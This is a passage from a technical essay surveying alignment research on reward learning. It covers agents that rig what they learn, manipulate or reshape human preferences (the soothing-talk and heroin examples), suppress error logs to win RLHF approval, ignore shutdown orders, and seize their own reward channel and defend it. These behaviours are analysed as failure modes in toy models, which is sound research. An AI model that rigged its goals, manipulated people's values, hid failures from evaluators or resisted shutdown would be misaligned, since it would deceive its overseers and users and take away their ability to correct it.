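An agent can exploit this gap. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that changes its goal to a win for the other colour. A white win and a black win each still have a probability of one half of being the goal, so the process is unriggable. If the agent wins half its games, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5. Pressing it is worth 1, because the agent then wants to lose and can resign.

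Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best policies. In the family example, the counterpart needs new reward functions such as $1.5R_B-0.5R_D$, where $R_B$ rewards banking and $R_D$ rewards medicine. This function penalizes medicine, although neither parent asked the child to avoid a career. The theorem also covers the chess player, so some uninfluenceable process leads to the same policy of pressing the switch and resigning. Making a process uninfluenceable therefore doesn't guarantee that its designer tied the right reward functions to the right facts.

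### An assistant with two owners

Suppose the household assistant has two owners, Ana and Ben, and takes its goal for the evening from the first one it asks. It knows that Ana will tell it to dust the shelves and Ben will tell it to scrub the oven. It scores 1 for doing the job it is given, minus 0.1 for the effort of dusting or 0.6 for the effort of scrubbing. If both owners are in the room, asking Ana leads to a score of 0.9 and asking Ben leads to 0.4, so the assistant asks Ana. It has learned nothing from her, since it knew both answers in advance, and has chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

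Now suppose Ana is at the far end of the garden, so that reaching her lowers utility by another 0.2 whichever job is right. If the assistant doesn't ask anyone, it gives each goal a probability of one half.

| Plan | Score if shelves are right | Score if the oven is right | Value to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Ana, then dust | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ask Ben, then scrub | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
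| Ask nobody, and dust | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The assistant walks down the garden because only that makes it certain that dusting is the goal. Yet dusting without asking would have scored 0.2 more under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that the agent picks a policy even though another is sure to do better under every candidate reward function.

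They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this sacrifice if it follows its best policy. A riggable process does not always lead to one, and none occurs in the version with both owners in the room. But they also prove that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of the reward functions. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another without changing the pattern of learning. For example, it could subtract 0.2 from both candidates whenever the assistant asks Ana. So whether a riggable learner sacrifices reward depends on the candidates, and a designer who is still learning what people want cannot count on favourable ones.

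Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid containing a mother, a father, a pile of money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1, and they scored the results by the career the mother would name. When she would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to hear her answer before collecting the money and scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them and took the money while still undecided, which was worth 4.9 by its own estimate and −0.1 by the mother's standard. When the parents' answers were independent, the process was unriggable, but the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 and scored 2.45 by the mother's standard.

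Armstrong and colleagues observe that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers could rule out rigging by insisting on uninfluenceable learning, but they would then have to settle in advance what counts as evidence about values, which leaves less room to correct a mistake in that choice.

### Values upstream of the agent

Learning is unbiased if the agent's expected future beliefs about values equal its present ones, whatever actions it takes. Armstrong used to call such a process "unbiasable", and *reward function learning the value function* equates that term with "unriggable". Learning is unbiased whenever values do not causally depend on the agent's actions, for instance because they are settled before its first action.

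The assistance game shows why. The human's reward parameter $\theta$ comes from the distribution $P_0$ before play begins. For any policy $\pi$, the robot's expected final probability for $\theta$ is

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,P(\theta\mid h)=\sum_h P(h,\theta\mid\pi)=P(\theta\mid\pi)=P_0(\theta).$$

Only the last step requires the robot's policy to have no effect on $\theta$. Values can still change for other reasons, as in the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, where preferences change but the players don't affect them.

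An AI whose learning is unbiased can still manipulate what it learns, as an example from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, shows. The AI could force a person to answer a question at random. If each answer was equally likely beforehand, the AI's expected beliefs stay the same, but the answer has nothing to do with what the person wants. Suppose the AI can achieve only one of two goals, each worth 1. Forcing an answer raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1 by its own calculation, but the person is no better off. A model with values upstream rules out this trick too, because a random answer carries no information about a preference that already existed.

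A designer can easily make the mistake of defining a person's values by what she says. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is defined by the rule "the customer wants home delivery if she says so when asked". The robot can then make home delivery the right goal by getting her to say the words. If her words are only evidence of a preference she already had, the robot gains nothing by getting her to say them. Supporters of the Bayesian approach have argued that deliberate manipulation then cannot arise. A robot that understands that it caused her answer will not treat the answer as evidence, and a robot that does not understand this has no reason to try to cause it. Armstrong replies that a robot with a wrong model of humans can still act in ways that look like manipulation to everyone else, such as giving someone heroin and interpreting the craving as a long-standing wish.

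Rohin Shah defends assistance games on similar grounds, arguing that a robot following an optimal policy for such a game should not be expected to rig its learning relative to the game's prior. A bad prior or update rule could still cause serious harm, but not through rigging. Armstrong agrees when the prior is really about things the agent cannot influence, but he adds that some procedures only appear to update a prior of this kind. For example, an agent could start with equal probabilities for cake and death and then adopt whatever its programmer says. This procedure is riggable because the programmer's words do not depend on a fact that existed before them.

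Shah's argument is correct about the model, and most of it follows from the equation above. How much protection it offers depends on whether people have values that the agent cannot change. Shah acknowledges that assistance games are nowhere near handling people who learn new preferences.

### When people really do change

People change in response to the systems they use. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The experiment suggests that a model that treats people's values as fixed leaves out a real effect, though it does not show that any algorithm changed people in order to score better.

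*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how an agent's actions can change a person's values. In an assistance game, the transition rule changes the state of the world, but $\theta$ stays fixed. In the paper's dynamic reward Markov decision process, the rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ changes both. Here $\theta$ stands for the person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

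In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at 100. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, the total for showing him conspiracy theories is positive from the third step on. No policy is best by both Bob's original reward function and his later one, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. The scores alone don't determine which reward function the AI should use. They could be identical if the first step were an exercise class Bob dreaded and the later ones were classes he had come to love, and many people would then side with the later Bob.

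Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue in such problems, which the household assistant can illustrate. Its owner minds dust, so she scores a cleaned evening at 0.9, after subtracting for effort, and a dusty one at 0. The assistant can spend ten evenings giving her soothing talks about dust instead of cleaning. After that, she no longer minds dust and scores a dusty evening at 1, but still scores a cleaned one at 0.9. If the assistant does nothing, her preferences stay the same. The assistant plans for 365 evenings.

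| Objective | Preferences that score each evening | What the assistant does | Fault that Carroll and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers that evening | Gives the talks, then idles | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers on the last evening | Gives the talks, then idles | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | Hers on the first evening | Cleans | Locks in early preferences, and can make the later person miserable |
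| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had if the assistant did nothing | Cleans | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers that evening, with any change to their natural course forbidden | Cleans | May allow little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Hers that evening, with no planning ahead | Cleans | Limits what the system can do, and some bad influence pays at once |
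| Privileged reward | One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Needs a contested moral judgment, and can still move her away from the chosen set |
| ParetoUD | All she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Never cleans | Often permits only inaction |

The real-time assistant scores 355 with the talks and 328.5 by cleaning. It would have cleaned if it had fewer than 100 evenings to plan for. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people who can change once and irreversibly. If the average score available after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon, because the loss from causing the change occurs only once. Shortening the horizon doesn't always prevent influence. A short-sighted recommender will choose clickbait, which gets an immediate reaction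 but erodes trust later, while a far-sighted one may not.

Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training language models on human ratings with final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have influenced them. The match is loose, and they also list this method as an example of myopic reward, because the ratings usually cover a single response.

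The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as high as doing nothing. From these policies, the AI chooses one that no other policy in the set beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. In the dusty house, the owner would lose 0.1 on every evening the assistant cleaned if she became relaxed, so ParetoUD rules out cleaning even though she is not relaxed yet and may never be.

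Armstrong's definitions help explain the pattern in the table. An assistant that takes its goal from the owner's final preferences has a riggable learning process, since the talks decide what those preferences will be. Initial, natural shifts and privileged reward are uninfluenceable because they depend on facts that the assistant cannot alter. These objectives also cannot respond when someone changes her mind for good reasons while living with the system. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences would go on encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought he arrived with.

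Uninfluenceable learning also leaves the agent free to change the person for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new standard. The assistant gains nothing by altering its own goal, and changes him only because that goal requires it.

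Several objectives depend on what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If the owner would get used to dust on her own in a house where nobody cleans, then cleaning would count as influence because it keeps her fussy, and constrained real-time reward would forbid it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. They also assume that the AI knows every possible reward function and how each one arises, so the eight objectives would disagree even if the AI knew the person perfectly. Their examples are deliberately small, and one failure per objective does not show how often each would fail. They remain cautiously optimistic because people without a theory of which self has authority still manage to help friends who are changing.

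### Later proposals for changing values

Much of the later work tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgments shift over repeated questions. A system should give someone's later answers more weight if she has thought harder about the cases, but use methods that tolerate noise if her answers merely fluctuate. It may not be possible to tell which is happening from the answers alone. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) likewise finds the distinction between legitimate change and undue influence hard to apply in practice.

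*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system trained only on past preferences gives no weight to the user's future selves. It suggests updating the model of the user quickly, which may partly prevent lock-in. Fast updates help when people change for their own reasons, but not when the system caused the change, since the dust-tolerant owner will sincerely report that she doesn't mind dust. An agent that plans ahead and expects its model of her to update quickly also has more to gain from the talks.

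Kanwal and Tran respond to Carroll and colleagues directly. They agree that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and argue that influence on preferences is neither avoidable nor always bad. Their alternative is to let the system pursue an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as a wish to earn more and a commitment to family. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures that conflict at each step, a policy is admissible only if

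$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\leq\varepsilon_{\text{coh}},$$

where $s_t$ is the person's situation, including her beliefs, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is a tolerance that someone has to set. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person approve of the whole course of events when she looks back from her final state.

Reflective endorsement on its own has the same weakness as final reward. After ten evenings of talks, the owner looks back and approves. Kanwal and Tran also want people's beliefs to stay well grounded and people to be protected from manipulation. Those requirements might rule out the talks if the assistant had told her anything false. If everything it said about dust was true, whether the talks were acceptable would depend on how much change in her preferences the designers had decided to allow.

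## When the assumed model of the human is wrong

An assistance game rules out rigging because the robot cannot change the person's values, but the proofs also assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. If that model is wrong, the robot can create a new preference in someone while treating it in its calculations as an existing preference that it has just discovered.

### The heroin model

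Armstrong's *Heroin model* shows how this can happen. A machine can force heroin on a person or leave her alone. She responds in one of five ways: she strongly seeks heroin, seeks it, is indifferent, avoids it, or strongly avoids it. Her response has almost no effect on utility and matters only as evidence of what she wants. She will strongly seek heroin if the machine forces it on her and moderately avoid it otherwise, but the machine does not know this at first.

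The machine considers 25 utility functions. Five are simple, one for each response, so $U_{-}$ stands for mild dislike of heroin and $U_{++}$ for strong liking. The other twenty are compound, with one attitude if the machine forces heroin on the human and another if it does not. The machine's model of the human assumes she is rational, so her response always matches the attitude that applies. The last row of the table relates to an objection discussed below.

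| Utility function | Worth of forcing heroin | Worth of leaving her alone | Predicted response if forced | Predicted response if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U_{--}$ | −2 | 2 | Strongly avoids | Strongly avoids |
| $U_{-}$ | −1 | 1 | Avoids | Avoids |
| $U_{++}$ | 2 | −2 | Strongly seeks | Strongly seeks |
| $U_{++,-}$ | 2 | 1 | Strongly seeks | Avoids |
| $U_{++,-}$, less 1000 if forced | −998 | 1 | Strongly seeks | Avoids |

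The machine starts with a sensible prior that gives $U_{--}$ and $U_{-}$ a probability of 0.45 each and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other 23 functions. Even if those 23 all assigned the highest possible value to forcing heroin on her, doing so would be worth only $0.45(-2)+0.45(-1)+0.1(2)=-1.15$. Leaving her alone is worth at least 1.15 by the same reasoning, so the machine does that.

Suppose that before acting, the machine learns exactly how she would respond in each case. Only $U_{++,-}$ predicts both responses, so its probability rises to 1, however small it was before. The machine now values forcing heroin on her at 2 and leaving her alone at 1, so it forces heroin on her. If she in fact mildly dislikes heroin, this choice scores −1 by her standard, whereas the machine's choice without the information scored 1. The machine still calculates that the information helped, because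 it now expects a score of 2.

The error is in the human model. Heroin makes people crave it whatever they wanted before, so a correct model would predict that she strongly seeks it after being forced to take it, whatever her utility function. The machine would then learn nothing from that response. It would still learn from her avoiding heroin when left alone, and would assign $U_{-}$ a probability of at least $0.45/0.55$, or about 82%. Leaving her alone would be worth 1, and forcing heroin on her at most about −0.45.

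More observation cannot correct the mistake, because a rational person with the values $U_{++,-}$ behaves exactly like a person with the values $U_{-}$ whom heroin overwhelms. Mindermann and Armstrong describe this ambiguity between planner and reward. Throughout, the machine treats the human's utility function as a historical fact that it cannot influence, so its learning is uninfluenceable according to its own model. According to the correct model, it behaves as if it were replacing her preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

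### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor objected in the comments on *Heroin model* that the set-up does not determine what the machine will do. Subtracting 1000 from $U_{++,-}$ for every outcome in which the machine forces heroin gives a function that predicts the same human behaviour. The person does not decide whether the machine forces heroin, and once it has, all her options are worth 1000 less, so she chooses the same one. But the new function makes forcing heroin worth −998.

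If the machine assigns probability $q$ to the shifted function and $1-q$ to the original, forcing heroin is worth $2-1000q$. The machine leaves her alone when $q$ exceeds 0.001, and no human response can change $q$. Armstrong's machine forces heroin only because his list of 25 functions omits the shifted one.

Armstrong replied that this problem arises whenever anyone compares utility functions, since adding a constant to one changes how it compares with the others without changing behaviour. Any comparison needs a normalisation, a convention for putting the functions on a common scale, which might also settle how the two branches of a compound function compare. He had in mind a machine that estimates the size of a reward from how hard the person pursues it, so her frantic search for heroin would be evidence that the heroin branch is worth more.

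Taylor preferred to check whether the person tries to cause or prevent the event that separates the branches. Someone who fights off the needle shows that the heroin branch is worse for her. If she never tries to affect the event, the machine should value the branches equally, which gives it no reason to affect the event either. Taylor also asked why craving should show that having heroin is good, when it could equally show that going without it is bad. An addict might want twice as much heroin as the machine can supply, so her new preferences might not be easier to satisfy.

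It is still disputed whether a reasonable normalisation would push machines towards manipulation. Armstrong thought it would, and that heroin was only a first step. Once the person was addicted, the machine could offer her more heroin for saying that whatever reward function it chose was her true one. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail because of the undetermined constants.

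Her objection refutes the claim that such a machine must force heroin, but it offers little reassurance, because the decision then depends on a prior that no evidence can correct. Her normalisation also requires the person to see the event coming and be able to act on it. If the person cannot, the machine treats the branches as equal, and any small side benefit of forcing heroin would be enough to make the machine do so.

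### How much error a human model can tolerate

Every model of a human is somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies the harmless errors for two standard models. If the learner assumes that people act optimally, essentially no misspecification is safe. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, the learned reward still leads to the right optimal policy as long as the person takes every action some of the time and her most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. If the learned reward also has to rank all other policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong estimate of how random the person's choices are.

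Even the weaker condition fails for someone who usually gives in to a craving she would do better to resist, because her most frequent action is not her best one.

### Errors that remove the reason to accept shutdown

In the off-switch game, the robot accepts shutdown because the human's order is evidence about its goal. Carey shows that a mistake in the robot's reward function can remove this reason. The human's reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, known only to her, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot chooses between a risky course worth $2-52\theta$ and a safe one worth 1, so the risky course is slightly better if $\theta=0$ and far worse if $\theta=1$. The human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow it, assuming she errs less than 1% of the time.

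There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot believes the risky course is worth $2+52\theta$. It then expects either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky course whatever it believes about $\theta$. In 5% of all games, the sign is wrong and $\theta=1$, so the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other game, her average would be $0.95\times2-2.5=-0.6$.

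Adding a button along the risky course that shuts the robot down, for a utility of 0, does not help. Under the faulty function, shutting down is never best for either value of $\theta$, so the robot treats an order to shut down as one of the human's rare mistakes. The robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, as the off-switch game requires, but it has the same reason to continue under both values it considers.

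Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage. How wrong it has to be depends on the robot's model of the human. Suppose the robot has the correct reward function and assumes that the human picks at random 1% of the time. An order to take the safe course is then 199 times as likely if $\theta=1$ as if $\theta=0$. The robot would ignore the order only if its initial probability for $\theta=1$ was below about 1 in 10,000. In this example, the robot would still obey if its prior was careless, but not if it gave $\theta=1$ zero probability.

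The theorems about obedient robots do not cover these cases because they assume that the robot's beliefs about $\theta$ are correct, given the evidence. One could test the human model by having the robot obey for a while and checking whether it predicts the human's orders, but a robot can pass this test and still act badly afterwards. Suppose its software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly, but once the trial is over it performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down after the trial.

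Hard-coding obedience to the button works better. The human can order the safe course and then shut the robot down if it ignores her. This strategy is worth 1 when the reward function is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. The improvement disappears if the faulty robot can take a route where the button is unavailable. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that people can verify, and that the robot must have no incentive to remove or bypass it.

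*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later stated a more general impossibility result for agents that maximise expected reward. The result assumes that shutting down gives zero reward forever and that some states people consider catastrophic have positive reward. The agents can also overwrite their own rewards, so, unlike Carey's example, the result does not isolate the effect of a wrong reward function.

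### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

A person who sees too little of what an AI system did can give sensible feedback that still misleads it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up. Dragan, who helped develop the assistance game, still recommends that AI systems stay uncertain about the reward, because this guards against accidental correlations in the data. She adds that it does not help when the feedback is systematically biased.

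*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a model on people's comparisons of its behaviour. The paper describes an evaluator who sees a record of what happened, forms a belief about the events behind it, and compares records by how good she expects those events to have been. RLHF treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything. If each course of events always produces the same record, then with unlimited data RLHF finds the policy whose records look best to her.

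In one example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. Success is worth another 10 and failure −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log, but the evaluator values a hidden failure at 1 less than a visible one. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with probability $s$ therefore values the log at $1-6s$.

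| What the agent does | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, $s=0.5$ | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, $s=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When installing CUDA has an even chance of success, the agent should try it with normal logging, but RLHF teaches it to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the learned policy looks better than the best policy because the evaluator overestimates it more. A more suspicious evaluator would solve the problem here. Once $s$ exceeds 5/6, the ambiguous log looks worse than an openly reported failure, and the agent stops hiding its errors.

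Suspicion causes a different problem when the CUDA installation will probably fail. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator reads the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts the installation anyway, with full logging, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation but achieves less real value. If the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Suppressing errors always looks better than stopping, because a failed attempt with errors suppressed leaves the same log as stopping, and a successful one leaves a better log.

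Whenever RLHF's best policy in this setting is not truly optimal, it provably shows at least one of these two faults relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. This can happen even when the evaluator is not foolish, because the trouble comes from her not knowing what the agent tends to do. If she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, the policy's apparent and true values would be the same.

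A better human model could include what the evaluator saw and how she interpreted it. Even a perfect model may leave the reward undetermined. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, her feedback will stay the same when we add 100 to the reward for success with suppression and subtract 100 from the reward for success without it. An agent that learned the altered rewards would suppress errors. The evidence cannot determine the difference in reward between the two branches, as with Taylor's 1000.

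In four small experiments, ordinary RLHF failed every time, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. It failed in the fourth because of the remaining ambiguity, which was also present in one of the three successes, so Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also prove that if the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than the result for people assumed to be optimal, but someone still has to specify what the evaluator would believe on seeing each possible record.

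### Assistants that hide things for the human's benefit

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a well-designed assistant should sometimes hide information from the human. The paper studies assistance games in which each player may see only part of the world. In these games, an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human strictly more information.

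In a simple case, sharing the human's true reward does remove the assistant's incentive to hide failures. Suppose an installation has an even chance of success, and the human can then run an experiment worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns on logging, she runs the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, because its reward depends on the result of her decision and not on her opinion of the assistant.

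An assistant that knows something the human does not may have to interfere with what she sees to tell her. Suppose she sees a list of six versions of a package, only two of which work with her other software. The assistant knows which two, but it can only remove entries from the list. If it removes nothing, she picks a working version a third of the time. If it removes the four that don't work, she always succeeds, even if she thinks the shortened list is complete. Someone who knew the assistant's policy would learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge interference this way, by whole policies rather than single actions, some optimal pair of policies involves none.

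An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In one example, she has to choose between two computers that both lack a graphics processor, and the assistant makes one appear to have it. The assistant learns from her choice whether she prefers a computer with a graphics processor, and can use this later when it schedules jobs for her. If she picks whichever computer looks best, the assistant cannot learn this from her choice without misleading her.

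In these two cases, the AI has no need to interfere if it and the human can communicate freely in both directions. Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to interfere to persist in practice, because real messages take time to read and people may not understand them.

Human error creates a further incentive, which can exist even when neither player has private information. In one example, the human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. She follows the Boltzmann rule, picking the better setting with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in expected value as she understands it.

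With the summary, $d=4$, so she chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she is almost always right when $d=7$ but only 73% of the time when $d=1$, and she gets 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore withholds the manual.

The advantage is small and depends entirely on the error rule. If she made the same proportion of mistakes whatever the stakes, the summary would not help her. An assistant with the wrong rule could withhold information she needed while calculating that it was helping her. An observer would also struggle to tell an assistant that shortens a list to guide its user from one that suppresses errors to win her approval, since both leave her with a less complete record.

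### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be holding it. A system that modeled this mistaken belief could interpret their approval as evidence that they wanted the ball grasped.

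Nobody forms beliefs about every detail of an AI's behaviour, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly each is present. Let $R(\omega)$ be how much the person values feature $\omega$, $\lambda(\omega)$ the extent to which it is really present, and $\epsilon(\omega)$ the extent to which she believes it is. The true value of an event and her rating of it are then

$$G=\sum_\omega \lambda(\omega)R(\omega),\qquad G_{\text{obs}}=\sum_\omega \epsilon(\omega)R(\omega).$$

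Suppose the household assistant sweeps the dirt under the rug. The evening then has two features that matter, a clear floor and dirt under the rug. The owner believes that only the clear floor is present, and rates the evening at 1. A standard learner infers that sweeping dirt under the rug is worth 1. A learner that models her belief infers only that a clear floor is worth 1. On a later evening, she lifts the rug, sees both features, and rates the evening at −1. The second learner can now infer that dirt under the rug is worth −2, and that the earlier evening was also worth −1, although she had rated it at 1.

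If she never believed there was dirt under the rug, the learner could not determine its value. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. A model is complete, for example, if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believes in at some point. The evaluator can therefore be wrong about many events, provided that she has considered each relevant possibility at some point and the learner knows when.

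The learner does not need to know the human's exact features either. Lang and Forré prove that it can use its own model in place of hers if that model is complete and covers hers, meaning that it can represent every set of values and ratings that her true model allows. They show that covering amounts to having a linear translation from the learner's features to hers that respects her beliefs about what she observes. Sparse autoencoders do something similar for a language model's internal activity, so they suggest building such belief models from large pretrained models. This suggestion is preliminary, and they do not test it.

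The method still depends on knowing what the evaluator believed. If the owner had noticed the dirt on the first evening and did not mind it, her rating of 1 would show that dirt under the rug is worth 0. A learner that assumed she had missed it would conclude nothing about the dirt. The ratings alone cannot distinguish these cases, so someone would have to ask her what she had seen, and her answer would also be human feedback.

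## When the agent treats the channel as a physical object

The owner's rating of the evening reaches the assistant through a microphone, a wire and a memory chip. Lang and Forré's learner allows for her mistaken beliefs but assumes a secure channel, meaning that the rating it receives is the one she gave. A capable agent can learn that the microphone is a physical object in the house, which the agent can cover, move or replace.

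### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study agents modelled on AIXI that can rewrite their own observations. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains the rest of the world, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. If the inner environment produces the observation $o_t^e$ at step $t$, the agent receives

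$$o_t=d_t(o_t^e).$$

Here $d_t$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. Initially, this program passes on every observation unchanged. The box stands for any way an agent could control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards.

A reinforcement learner sets the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if a world without a box would give perfect rewards. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

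$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, this threshold is two thirds, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch but cannot prevent it, because the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work already earns the maximum.

An agent whose goal depends on its observations, such as seeing a finished wall, has the same problem. For Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, the credit for success halves with each step it takes. If the wall takes ten steps to build but only four steps of false images to fake, the agent fakes it once $P$ exceeds $2^{4-10}$, or 1 in 64. An agent that tries to predict its observations feeds itself a sequence so simple that its predictions are always right. The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that mostly leaves the box alone, because images it programmed itself teach it nothing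 about the world. But it seeks only knowledge, so it would not be much use for other tasks, such as building a wall.

Ring and Orseau then place the agent's own code in the environment, where something else could overwrite it. In their example, the agent's program either survives or is replaced by a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The reinforcement learner has fixed its reward at 1, so it gets that reward exactly as long as its code is intact, and it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still see the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau offer most of this as informal argument about idealised agents, but it suggests that an agent in control of its reward would defend that control.

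### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* responds to the delusion box by changing what the utility function is about. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$. It then computes utility from the states of the world in that model. In simplified notation,

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(z),$$

where $z$ is a possible sequence of world states and $u_q(z)$ is how good that sequence is.

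Suppose a cleaning robot can hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. If its utility depended on the camera image, holding up the photograph would have a utility of 1. Under Hibbard's definition, the robot uses its model to estimate the probability that the floor will be clean if it holds up the photograph and does no cleaning. If that probability is 0.1, holding up the photograph has an expected utility of 0.1, and if cleaning works 95% of the time, cleaning has an expected utility of 0.95. The robot has no reason to deceive itself, because its model predicts both the false image and the dirty floor behind it.

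This requires someone to tell the robot which part of its model is the floor. The robot has not yet learned that model when the designers write the utility function, so they have to write a specification that the robot will later match to some structure in it. Hibbard acknowledges that such specifications are prior assumptions about the environment and will not work in every environment. He expects the approach to work for agents designed to act in the physical world, and supports it with two worked examples rather than a general theorem.

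The channel matters again at the matching step. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes designers who want an apricot on a plate and reward an agent when its sensors report one. They intend placing a real apricot there to be the only effective way to produce the report, but a more capable agent will have other ways. In Arbital's toy version, hidden variables $E_{1,t},\ldots,E_{n,t}$ describe the environment at time $t$, and a camera image $S_t$ depends on them in a complicated way. A designer could specify the goal as "whichever hidden variable was present in these labelled images". If every labelled image shows a real apricot, the specification fits both the variable for apricots and a variable for light that looks like an apricot when it reaches the lens.

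### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

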